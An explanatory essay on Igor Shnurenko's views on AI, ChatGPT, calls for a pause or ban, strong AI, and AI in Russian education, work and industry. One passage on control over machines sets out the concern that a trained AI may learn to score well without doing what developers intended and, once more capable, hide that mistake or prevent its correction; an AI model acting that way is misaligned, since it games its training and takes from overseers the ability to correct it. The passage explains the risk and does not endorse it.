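# Igor Shnurenko on ChatGPT and generative AI

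## Who is Igor Shnurenko, and what did he think of AI before ChatGPT?

Igor Anatolievich Shnurenko is a Russian writer and lecturer who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) changes the people who use it and makes them easier to control. He set out his theory between 2020 and March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *«Темная онтология» в историческом контексте «отрицания сознания»* ("'Dark Ontology' in the Historical Context of the 'Denial of Consciousness'", 2020), he listed himself as a lecturer at the TechnoScience Library, part of Moscow's public library system, and an expert of the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank. According to *Igor Shnurenko*, a promotional biography from his Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad, he also founded a technology media business, writes screenplays and has published articles in English on cybernetics and the digital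 economy as Cyril Gilson. He runs a YouTube channel, AntiTuring, and a Telegram channel, "Zemlya svobodnykh" ("Land of the Free").

### Books and dates

Shnurenko's books were translated after the originals came out, so a translation's date can make an old opinion look new. The Moscow house Nashe Zavtra published *The Demon Within*, his general book on AI, in 2021. The Bulgarian translation went on sale on 10 November 2022, twenty days before ChatGPT. The Bulgarian edition of *To Kill Leviathan* came out on 15 February 2024, but the publisher gives no date for the Russian original, so the Bulgarian date alone doesn't show whether he wrote any of it with ChatGPT in mind. The publisher also gives no original date for *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus*, which Iztok-Zapad describes as a study of how technology "hacks" the psyche and turns individuals into predictable parts of a global network. It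 also lists a dystopian novel, *The Tower Manager*, and a book on transhumanism, *The God Killer*.

Iztok-Zapad published *The Demon Within* in its "Katechon" series. Earlier titles include Immanuel Wallerstein's *Historical Capitalism*, a standard work of sociology, but also a book by the Russian nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin and Edward Griffin's *The Creature from Jekyll Island*, a conspiracy history of the American central bank. Shnurenko draws on a similar mixture in his own writing.

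### Language models, and what he had written about them

ChatGPT is a chat program built on a large language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on very large amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point, it uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The technique was older, and OpenAI had already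 presented GPT-3 in 2020, so Shnurenko was writing when fluent machine text existed but few people outside the field had used it.

Shnurenko (2022) opens *Демонът отвътре*, the Bulgarian text of *The Demon Within*, by observing that "smart things" already write, read, think and decide for people. One chapter, "Writers' Factories and Readers' Farms", has sections on natural language understanding and on literature after the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence. Another section is about a chatbot that had studied Wikipedia.

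The introduction also briefly explains why the technology worked. Shnurenko writes that the AI of the twentieth century still rested on mathematical logic, which probabilistic and statistical models have since almost entirely replaced. These models succeeded in computer vision and in imitating human language, which persuaded "technocrats" that they could do everything. His example is predicting what will happen outside the window in the next second. A scientist once needed theories for that, from gravitation to quantum mechanics. Now the technocrats think it is enough to record many videos of the view, feed them to a supercomputer and have it calculate the statistics. Shnurenko fears that this kind of prediction will destroy what remains of European science, since it requires no intuition, education or experience. His description of the method is fair and applies to ChatGPT with little adjustment,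 although he was writing about data science in general.

In the same pages, he treats AI as an industry with a long supply chain. For a Congolese boy, AI is work in a cramped tin mine. For a Chinese engineer, it is rows of servers that need cooling, and for Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, it is the core of a business that all the others support. Later chapters cover the minerals, the data and the poorly paid people who label the data. The user comes last in this chain, as a resource. In what he calls the economy of attention, companies buy and sell a person's attention while that person consumes "content" and stops thinking critically.

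### The denial of consciousness

The 2020 paper, published in the Moscow journal *Filosofskie nauki*, provides the philosophical basis for these views, though it never discusses language models. It criticizes thinkers whom Shnurenko, following the British philosopher Galen Strawson, calls "deniers" of consciousness. Strawson's list includes Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty and Daniel Dennett. Shnurenko adds the American philosopher Levi Bryant, who posted numbered theses called "Axioms for a Dark Ontology" on his blog in 2013. In them, Bryant claims that existence has no plan, that nothing exists without a physical basis, and that humans are one kind of animal among others.

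Shnurenko makes two main objections. The first is that if all experience is an illusion, then so is the experience of being under an illusion, and anyone who makes this claim faces the paradox of the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars. He supports this with thought experiments about knowledge that only experience can give. The best known is Frank Jackson's about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. The question is whether she learns something new when she first sees a red tomato. His second objection is that Bryant blames history's worst abuses on people's certainty that they serve a historical goal or an afterlife, but describes a world in which such moral judgments have no place.

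Neither objection is decisive. Dennett and his allies reply that an illusion of experience is a mistaken judgment the brain makes about itself, which it can make without having the inner experience in dispute. Someone who thinks everything has a physical basis can also hold moral views without contradiction, because a view about what exists doesn't settle what is worth caring about. The Mary argument is stronger, and philosophers still disagree about it.

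Shnurenko argues in the paper that technocrats equate free will with freedom of choice. Robots can already choose between algorithms, so on the technocrats' view they already have roughly as much free will as people. He argues that equating robots with people is the same as equating people with robots, and that technocrats end up preferring robots, which are predictable, to humans, who have moods and relate to the world as a whole in ways nobody can calculate. He associates this outlook with Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum and promoter of the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", and calls Bryant's theses a manifesto for "Schwab's technocrats".

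That last link is the weak one, because a blog post by a philosopher with a modest following is little evidence of what a technocratic elite wants. Shnurenko states that researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and AI took notice of Bryant's theses, but he names no researchers and cites no sources. He also describes Bryant as Strawson's colleague at the University of Texas at Austin, but Bryant teaches at Collin College, a community college near Dallas. Iztok-Zapad says that the paper "sparked a broad debate", but doesn't name anyone who took part.

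### The theory in the March 2022 interview

On 16 March 2022 Shnurenko recorded a long interview in which he combined these pieces into one theory. He starts from the claim that people are already estranged from themselves, a condition he thinks is older than computers. He cites Karl Marx, who held that wage workers become estranged from what they make, from their own activity and finally from their own human nature, and then face the product of their labour as an alien power. Shnurenko thinks a person in this state has only weak control over their own mind.

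Devices and social networks then exploit the weakness. In Shnurenko's theory, technology does not have to overpower people, because they have already half given themselves up. He calls the result the "hacked human", someone so estranged from their own mind that outside systems can steer them, and who welcomes being steered.

When this happens to very many people at once, he says, a "synthetic unconscious" forms between them. The term plays on the "collective unconscious" of the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, a deep layer of inherited images and patterns that he believed all humans share and that shows itself in myths and dreams. Shnurenko's version is an artificial replacement made of neural networks, devices and virtual worlds. He calls the machine of algorithms that runs it the "digital Leviathan", and thinks this machine already steers technology and absorbs human consciousness. The name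 recalls Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which pictured the state as a giant composed of its subjects.

The early steps raise questions that research could answer, such as whether lonely or dissatisfied people are easier for a recommendation system to influence, and whether heavy use makes them more so. The later steps are much harder to test, because it is unclear what evidence would distinguish a synthetic unconscious from many people looking at similar feeds.

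Shnurenko's 2022 description of a machine of algorithms already in charge is also in some tension with his 2020 paper, which treated the belief that a "superconsciousness" could arise by itself out of flows of information as an article of faith among his opponents. The two positions are consistent only if the Leviathan has no mind. That is probably what he means, since in the same interview he denied that strong AI is possible. The paper also suggests how a mindless system could rule. In it he wrote that an elite that plans history loses its own freedom too, because it ends up having to follow the plan. This suggests, though it is an inference from the earlier text, that the digital Leviathan is a scheme of control that its builders no longer control.

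### What developers believe

The interview gives the theory a human cause. Nearly all the developers he has met, Shnurenko said, think that consciousness and free will are illusions. He had made similar claims before. In 2020 he called such ideas widespread among scientists and engineers, with no survey behind the statement, and in *The Demon Within* Shnurenko wrote that programmers regard whatever mathematics does not explain as mysticism, consciousness and free will included. Against their confidence he set the roundworm, which specialists have studied for decades without being able to say what it will do in the next second. (He gives the worm 800 neurons. *C. elegans*, the species that laboratories use, has 302 in its usual form.)

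Shnurenko's three statements, made over two years, repeat the same personal impression. It is easy to believe that he has met engineers who talk this way, but his statements can't show how common the view is. He didn't choose the people or the questions systematically, and a writer known for attacking a belief tends to get into arguments with people who hold it. The phrase "consciousness is an illusion" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody feels anything, or only that the mind is not what it seems from the inside, and a developer could accept the second claim and reject the first.

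Even if he is right about the numbers, it does not follow that the belief shapes the products. A company that makes its money from advertising has reason to hold its users' attention whatever its engineers think about free will, and Shnurenko's own chapters on the attention economy explain the behaviour of social networks better than the metaphysics does.

### Investors and the science databases

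Shnurenko also claimed in the interview that large investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard steer science through Web of Science and Scopus. These databases record which journals count as serious and how often researchers cite each article. Universities and ministries use them to judge scientists, so a journal outside them attracts fewer authors.

Web of Science belongs to Clarivate, a company listed in New York, and Scopus belongs to the publisher Elsevier, part of the London-listed group RELX. BlackRock and Vanguard are the world's largest fund managers, and much of the money they manage is in index funds, which buy shares in nearly every large listed company in proportion to its size. As expected, they hold shares in the owners of scientific databases, as they do in supermarkets and railways.

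Shnurenko would need evidence for several steps between owning shares and choosing research topics. The funds would have to press the companies' managers on scientific content, the managers would have to change the rules for admitting journals to favour some subjects, and editors and researchers would have to follow. Both databases admit whole journals, on criteria such as peer review and citation, and index plenty of work hostile to technology companies and finance.

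A more modest version of the complaint holds, because rankings influence what scientists write and where they send it, and critics in many countries have objected to this. In Russia, though, much of the pressure came from the state. A decree that Vladimir Putin signed in May 2012 set a target for the country's share of articles in Web of Science, and universities passed the demand down to their staff. The owners have power over access, but that is different from deciding what a country's scientists study. After the invasion of Ukraine, and days before the interview, Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, announced that it would end its commercial activity in Russia.

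### A book without panic?

Vladimir Ovchinsky, a former head of Interpol's Russian bureau, recommended Shnurenko's *The Demon Within* (2022) as perhaps the first book in Russian to avoid both "exuberant expectations and panicky fears" about AI. Parts of the introduction support this description. Shnurenko complains that myths, propaganda from interested parties and conspiracy theories have replaced analysis. He wants AI to raise people's creative and cognitive abilities, and he insists that the future is open. He says that those who announce that machines will rule the world are trying to make it come true.

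A few pages earlier, however, he writes of the "so-called" coronavirus pandemic, says that the new world does not need so many people and adds that "we already see" their number being regulated, "mildly for now". He offers no evidence for this, and it is hard to call it calm. The interview fits Ovchinsky's description even less. Shnurenko expects no thinking machine, so he remains free of the exuberant expectations, but his fear of a Leviathan that is already absorbing human consciousness is panicky by most standards. In March 2022 he thought the danger great enough to call for bans.

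## What is on record of his response to ChatGPT, OpenAI and the calls for a pause?

Shnurenko made that call eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The search found no dated statement by him from after the release on ChatGPT, OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman or Elon Musk. It also found none on the pause letter of March 2023 or the extinction statement of May 2023, in which researchers and executives warned about AI. The search may have missed some statements, because it was short and did not target the letter or the extinction statement. It also left out *The God Killer* and his YouTube and Telegram channels, where he would most likely have commented on the news.

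Shnurenko has published at least one book since ChatGPT's release, *The Epstein Archipelago* (Sofia, 2026), which he wrote specially for his Bulgarian publisher. It is about Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and sex offender. The book may touch on AI, since Epstein gave money to AI researchers, but no statement from it on ChatGPT has turned up, nor has any later article on these subjects under his pen name, Cyril Gilson.

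Whether he would have signed either letter is therefore a matter of inference from what he said in March 2022.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would check that developers followed them.

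The signatories did not ask for a general halt to AI development, and ChatGPT could have stayed on the market. They also asked lawmakers for longer-term measures, including specialised regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They worried about propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and they objected to leaving decisions about these risks to unelected technology leaders. A thread on Linux.org.ru, a Russian forum for programmers, carried the passage on these concerns in Russian under the names of Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

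No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, had registered a new AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July as xAI.

Some critics thought the signatories asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, refused to sign and argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Shnurenko's chapters on tin mines and data labellers are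 closer to this criticism than to the letter.

### The extinction statement and the calls for a prohibition

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not estimate the risk, explain how extinction might happen or ask for any particular measure, so people who disagreed about policy could easily sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of the three leading Western laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

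Altman had spoken this way before. Tristan Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT...*, reported that Altman had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". That was two months after ChatGPT came out and four months before the statement.

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a conditional promise to pause. Each would define the levels of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those levels.

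In October 2025, two and a half years after the call for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute organised a more radical appeal. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

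### Taxes, bans and ethics conferences

Shnurenko had wanted bans from the start. In the March 2022 interview he said that taxes and limits on funding would once have been enough to restrain AI, but that it now had to be banned as radically as human cloning. His proposed remedy was more severe than the pause letter's and closer to that of the 2025 appeal. The pause letter also cited human cloning, in a footnote, as an example of a technology that society had managed to stop.

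The comparison with human cloning has some merit. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, Russia passed a temporary ban in 2002 and later extended it, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a child. But few people wanted to clone humans in the first place, and neither companies nor armies stood to gain much from it. AI earns money and has military uses, so the pressure to break a ban would be far greater. A ban on AI would also be harder to define than a ban on cloning children, because the same language model can translate a letter, write a computer virus or flatter a lonely user. The one practical advantage is that inspectors could in principle detect the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Taxes and funding limits would also target large training runs, by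 making them more expensive.

In the interview, Shnurenko also welcomed Europe's data rules but thought them too weak. The main law at the time was the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, which lets regulators fine a company up to four per cent of its worldwide turnover. Its first major application to ChatGPT gives some support to both opinions. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The order achieved more than the 30,000 signatures calling for a pause. Four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of one's data. The regulator had changed how OpenAI treated personal data, but not what the program did to its users.

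The European Union has since gone further, in a way that should have pleased him. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. No other large jurisdiction has come as close to outlawing the "hacking" of people that he writes about. But the ban is narrow, because regulators have to show both the distortion and the harm, which would be difficult for an ordinary feed that merely keeps people scrolling. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

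Shnurenko dismissed conferences on AI ethics as theatre. Some recent examples supported him. Sber, Yandex and other large Russian companies had signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in Moscow in October 2021. Google had announced an outside ethics council in 2019 and dissolved it within about a week, after protests over its members. But the dismissal is too sweeping, because ethics work sometimes leads to law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, and European legislators later took most of their legal definition of AI from the organisation. Researchers also gave legislators and companies a concrete reason to restrict face recognition by measuring its errors on dark-skinned women.

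### Control over people, control over machines

In 2022 Shnurenko said that some private AI projects were already out of control. A year later, the pause letter's signatories made nearly the same complaint about an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. He and the signatories also rejected letting a few companies decide for everyone.

Shnurenko mainly fears that AI will give someone, or some system of algorithms, control over people. The signatories shared some of this worry, as their passage on propaganda shows, but many of them also feared that people would lose control over the machines. Their reasoning starts from how developers make these systems. Developers train a neural network by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn to score well without learning what they intended. They can notice and correct the mistake while the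 system is weak, but a system better than they are at planning and at finding flaws in computer security might hide the mistake or prevent the correction.

Shnurenko's denial that machines can have minds does not answer this argument, because the argument does not depend on machines having minds. A chess program beats its opponent without wanting anything in the human sense. His digital Leviathan is mindless and escapes human direction, so he has little reason to reject the signatories' fear on principle. Iztok-Zapad advertises *The Demon Within* as a book about, among other things, the danger of losing control over autonomous systems, though in the interview he emphasizes the control of people.

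Some of his Russian colleagues doubt that AI could subjugate people. In *Может ли искусственный интеллект подчинить человека?* ("Can Artificial Intelligence Subjugate Humans?", 2024), Vadim Rozin of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow compares human and artificial intelligence and disputes the main arguments for subjugation. The article appeared in the journal that had published Shnurenko's paper four years earlier.

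Shnurenko would have found the extinction statement harder to accept than the pause letter. He complains in *The Demon Within* that people who announce the rule of machines are trying to bring it about, and now the heads of the companies building the machines were warning that the machines might kill everyone. He could easily have taken the statement for advertising or more theatre, though that is a guess. The suspicion would be unfair to some of the signatories. Hinton had left Google that same month to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio had no AI product to sell.

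### Two Russian doubts about stopping AI

The practical objection to a pause is that a halt in one place leaves everyone else free to continue. In Infox.ru's *IT-эксперт объяснил, почему современный ИИ – ненастоящий* ("An IT Expert Explained Why Modern AI Is Not Real", 2026), an IT expert applies this to the United States after the Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, arguing that an American moratorium on opening new data centres could not stop the development of AI. This is probably right about data centres, since existing ones would keep running and companies could build new ones abroad. The objection is weaker against the pause letter, whose signatories wanted to stop particular training runs wherever they took place and anticipated this objection by asking for all key developers to take part.

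Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and artificial intelligence at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, raises the difficulty of getting everyone to take part. In *Аналитик Кузнецов: угрозы развития ИИ реальны* ("Analyst Kuznetsov: The Threats from AI Development Are Real", 2026), published by the state-funded broadcaster RT, he accepts that the threats are real but expects effective international control to be extremely hard to set up. Russia's own conduct supports his view. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted by 152 to 4 for a resolution that only expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked for a report. Russia was one of the four governments that voted against it, and Shnurenko's radical ban would need their agreement.

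### Is strong AI impossible?

Shnurenko said in the interview that strong AI is unattainable in principle. People use the term in two senses, and his claim is more defensible in one than in the other.

In the first, strong AI is a machine that can do all the mental work people do. In March 2022 many researchers thought this was far off. By late 2026 AI systems write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Even the sceptic Alexander Kugaevskikh grants in an October 2026 article on RuNews24.ru that AI can solve a wide range of problems, form strategies and surpass people in breadth of knowledge. Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University in St Petersburg, does not think people can hand over the management of complex systems any time soon, because models still make things up and do not set their own goals.

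Those are real limits, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such systems already count as generally intelligent. But Shnurenko said that strong AI was impossible in principle, not just far away. That claim requires a barrier that no machine can cross, and machines have since crossed most of the barriers people used to propose, such as fluent conversation and original mathematics. His roundworm example doesn't show that such a barrier exists. Nobody may be able to predict a worm's next movement, but engineers can match what an animal does without predicting or copying the animal, as they did with flight. Developers have also built language models whose output they can't predict in detail.

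A cruder way to defend the claim is to deny that any of this is AI. In ПРАЙМ's *Искусственного интеллекта не существует, заявил IT-эксперт* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist, an IT Expert Has Stated", 2026), the IT expert Ilya Korneychuk maintains that AI does not exist and that there is no sign of it appearing soon. This redefines the term without changing what the systems can do. It is also a weaker claim than Shnurenko's, because it leaves open that AI may appear later.

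In the second sense, strong AI is a machine with a real mind, one that understands and experiences things. The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term in this sense in 1980, along with his best-known argument against the idea. In that argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he sends back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules, so in Searle's view running a program can't be enough for understanding.

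The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and records, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand nothing. His critics think this begs the question by assuming that the man's report settles what the larger process understands.

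Progress in AI can't settle this dispute, since Searle assumed from the beginning that the answers were perfect. A language model's fluent talk about its feelings proves little, because it has learned from vast numbers of texts in which people talk about theirs, but its successes are no reason to think that it feels nothing. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. On some theories, the right organisation of information is enough, whatever the machine is made of, while on others consciousness depends on living tissue or on a physical structure that ordinary computers lack. In Russia, the philosopher Oleg Gabrielyan of the Crimean Federal University expressed the doubt in the title of his 2024 article *К вопросу о принципиальной (не)возможности сильного искусственного интеллекта* ("On the Fundamental (Im)possibility of Strong Artificial Intelligence").

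Shnurenko may be right about consciousness, but Searle's argument doesn't support the words "in principle". Searle considered the brain a kind of machine and allowed that people might one day build another machine that thinks, provided it reproduced whatever in the brain causes thought. He ruled out only that running a program could be enough by itself.

### Civilian and military AI

Shnurenko also forecast in the interview, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that civilian AI would advance far more slowly than military AI. The forecast had some historical basis, since the American military paid for satellite navigation and the network that grew into the internet before civilians benefited from either.

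With generative AI, by contrast, civilian companies built the leading language models, sold them to the public and only then adapted them for armies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It would have had little reason to do so if it had far better models of its own. Secret programmes may exist, but a large one would need the same scarce chips and specialists as the commercial laboratories and would be hard to conceal entirely.

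His case is stronger on the battlefield. The war in Ukraine has greatly accelerated work on drones that find and follow a target by themselves after losing contact with the operator. But much of this work also relies on civilian technology. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a computing module from the American company Nvidia, which sells such modules for robots and cameras. According to an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank, language models are likely to reach weapons by the same route. As developers make the models smaller and reduce the power they use, both robots and compact autonomous weapons will be able to run them without a distant data centre.

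The forecast was therefore wrong about language models, and he needs to account for this when he calls for bans. Armies take so much from civilian companies that restricting those companies would slow weapons development too, whereas a ban on civilian AI would leave the worst danger untouched if the military were far ahead on its own. This reliance on civilian companies also makes governments at war unlikely to agree to a ban.

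## What does he expect AI to do to work, education and thinking in Russia?

Shnurenko's forecasts about Russian schools, work and technology come from the same interview of 16 March 2022. No later dated statement by him on jobs, schools, universities, writing or the habit of thinking has been found. In an undated profile, the publisher Iztok-Zapad says he warns against technological determinism and the erosion of individuality, but these are not his own words, and they fit his 2021 book as well as anything newer.

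### The child marked out to be a stoker

In the interview he called individual learning paths and the digital school environment totalitarian. He objected that an algorithm would assign each person a place in life, and gave the example of a child selected to become a stoker. The result would resemble a caste system in which software, instead of birth, determines a person's place.

He had in mind the experiment with a "digital educational environment" that the Russian government ordered in December 2020. It was to run in more than a dozen regions until the end of 2022, and some parents' groups campaigned against it.

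Individual learning paths are usually created by a simple process. A program estimates from a pupil's answers how much the pupil knows, picks a remaining exercise that the pupil has a fair chance of solving, then updates the estimate and repeats the process. Two pupils may do different exercises to prepare for the same exam. Podbolotova, Adamsky, Kolachev and colleagues (2026), in *Персонализированная обратная связь на основе искусственного интеллекта* ("Personalised Feedback Based on Artificial Intelligence"), propose using a language model to give master's students in the humanities individual comments. According to UNN's *The Impact of AI on Education*, Yevhen Kudriavets, Ukraine's first deputy education minister, thinks AI can help create individual learning paths for Ukrainian students if people use it ethically.

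So the technique is not totalitarian in itself, but it would become so if the authorities used the same records to determine where a pupil ends up and the pupil could not appeal or change course.

Shnurenko also thought the plan was technically unworkable. Judging from his other writing, this is probably because he believes human behavior can't be calculated. Scientists can't predict what a roundworm will do in the next second, so on this view they are unlikely to predict a child's career.

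Good evidence supports him on this point, though he didn't cite it. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home. Even the best machine-learning models predicted poorly, and they did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. Choosing a child's next exercise is far easier for a program than choosing an occupation, because the choice can be checked within minutes.

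The plan can be both unworkable and frightening if "unworkable" means that the algorithm would judge children wrongly, because a government can enforce wrong judgments. Enforcement can even make them come true. A child who receives only a stoker's training will probably become a stoker, and the records will then show a correct prediction. Something similar happened on a small scale in Britain in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams. The English regulator calculated grades with a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results, and lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government dropped the formula within days, a retreat that Russians would find harder to force.

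His larger theory does not fit so well, because if people are as open to outside steering as his "hacked human", a system that sorts them should work rather smoothly.

Since 2022 Russia has built parts of what he feared. Schools use a state platform called My School, and a career-guidance programme, Ticket to the Future, gives teenagers online tests and recommends subjects and occupations. Teenagers are free to ignore the advice, which is the decisive difference from what he feared. The government does steer young people towards manual trades, but by older means. A 2025 law allows it to cap fee-paying student numbers in university courses it considers overcrowded, which pushes some school-leavers towards vocational colleges.

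Exams also sorted children long before anyone proposed using an algorithm to do it. Maria Dobryakova (2023), an educator at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, notes in *ChatGPT*, a set of slides on cheating from March, that an exam is a pass to the next stage and to privileges, so social mobility runs through a "bottleneck". That gives students a reason to cheat. An algorithm might sort children more harshly than exams do if it began earlier and never allowed a second attempt.

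### Who gets the work, and who writes

The stoker example concerns who gets which job. After ChatGPT appeared, the urgent question became how many jobs would survive. In a 2023 editorial for the journal *Higher Education in Russia*, *ChatGPT в высшем образовании и науке* ("ChatGPT in Higher Education and Science"), the philosophers Evgeny Ivakhnenko and Vladimir Nikolsky reported fears that the program would take work from many people whose jobs consist of communication. They thought it could already do routine news journalism and supply a television writer with a plot twist.

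Shnurenko had touched on this in his chapter about "writers' factories", and Russian publishing has since moved some way in that direction. Realnoe Vremya's *'The legal system won't protect here'* describes authors who use AI for plots, dialogue and whole chapters, while Russia has no established practice on who owns the rights to the result. The novelist Shamil Idiatullin is less worried, and in Realnoe Vremya's *Shamil Idiatullin* he calls the idea that AI will replace writers overrated. The same article reports that hundreds of machine-written stories swamped the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* in early 2023. Those stories took up the editors' time, which is a different harm from putting good writers out of work, and it falls on newcomers if magazines respond by refusing work from writers they don't know.

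The Russian state wants more people to work with AI. Its revised national strategy of February 2024 sets a target of 80 per cent of workers with skills in using AI by 2030, up from 5 per cent in 2022. In November 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered a national plan for introducing generative AI and a headquarters to oversee the industry. Realnoe Vremya's *How AI in Russia violates consumer rights and shapes the political agenda*, which reported the order, also cites a survey of the general population in which 63 per cent of Russians had used AI in the past year. The most common use was a voice assistant, at 31 per cent. The 63 per cent figure therefore overstates how many people Shnurenko's warning could apply to, since asking a voice assistant for the weather does not amount to handing over one's thinking.

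### American copies, then Chinese ones

Shnurenko said in the interview that Russian AI systems copy American ones and that sanctions would cut off access to the originals. The first claim was fair, since in 2020 the state-controlled bank Sber had released ruGPT-3, a Russian-language model that followed OpenAI's published design and naming. The second was already coming true when he spoke, because the chipmaker Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia earlier that month.

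Russian companies nevertheless introduced their own rivals to ChatGPT within half a year of its launch. Sber opened GigaChat to invited testers in April 2023, and the internet company Yandex added YandexGPT to its voice assistant, Alice, in May. Both are large language models that use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in 2017. Nearly all their competitors use it too, including the Chinese models and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Engineers normally build on published methods, so using the transformer doesn't make the Russian models copies any more than it makes ChatGPT a copy of Google's work.

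Russia's dependence on foreign hardware is more serious. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a forerunner of YandexGPT with 100 billion parameters, after training it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. Sber's supercomputer Christofari Neo also runs on Nvidia chips. Both companies bought the equipment before the war, and Russia makes nothing comparable. Some newer chips still reach Russia through third countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024, for example, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped advanced servers there. Such smuggling is expensive and makes it hard to plan a large data centre.

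He seems not to have foreseen that developers abroad would give strong models away. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and Russians reach it through foreign phone numbers and software that hides their location. But anyone can download an open model, and sanctions hardly affect that. Yandex started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in early 2025, from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Sber says it trained its largest GigaChat model from scratch, but the design closely follows the models of another Chinese company, DeepSeek.

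A borrowed model trained mainly on English has a token vocabulary suited to English, so it splits Russian words into more pieces, which makes it slower and less accurate. Andryushchenko, Godunova, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) compare ways of replacing that vocabulary, which costs much less than training a new model. Shnurenko was therefore right that Russia would depend on foreigners, but only half right about which ones.

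### Is it only computer security?

He also complained that Russian officials reduce the danger of AI to computer security, though Iztok-Zapad presents him as an independent cybersecurity expert himself.

In Russian official usage, "information security" covers much more than viruses and stolen data. The doctrine that Putin approved in 2016 lists foreign influence on the population, especially the young, as a threat to traditional values. Academics have applied this broad meaning to chatbots. In *Culturological reconstruction of ChatGPT's socio-cultural threats and information security of Russian citizens*, Pavel Bylevskiy counts the program's social and cultural effects among the threats to citizens' information security. Bylevskiy teaches in a department of international information security at Moscow State Linguistic University.

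More recently, officials have discussed effects of AI unrelated to security. *Искусственный интеллект может убить цифровые платформы* ("Artificial Intelligence May Kill Digital Platforms"; CNews, 2026) reports Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko's warning in October that AI may threaten the existence of online platforms because users will be able to settle their business without intermediaries. *AI has already reached literature* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that Vladimir Medinsky, a presidential assistant who also heads the Writers' Union, called AI in literature a "harsh reality" for which the industry must learn to build new rules.

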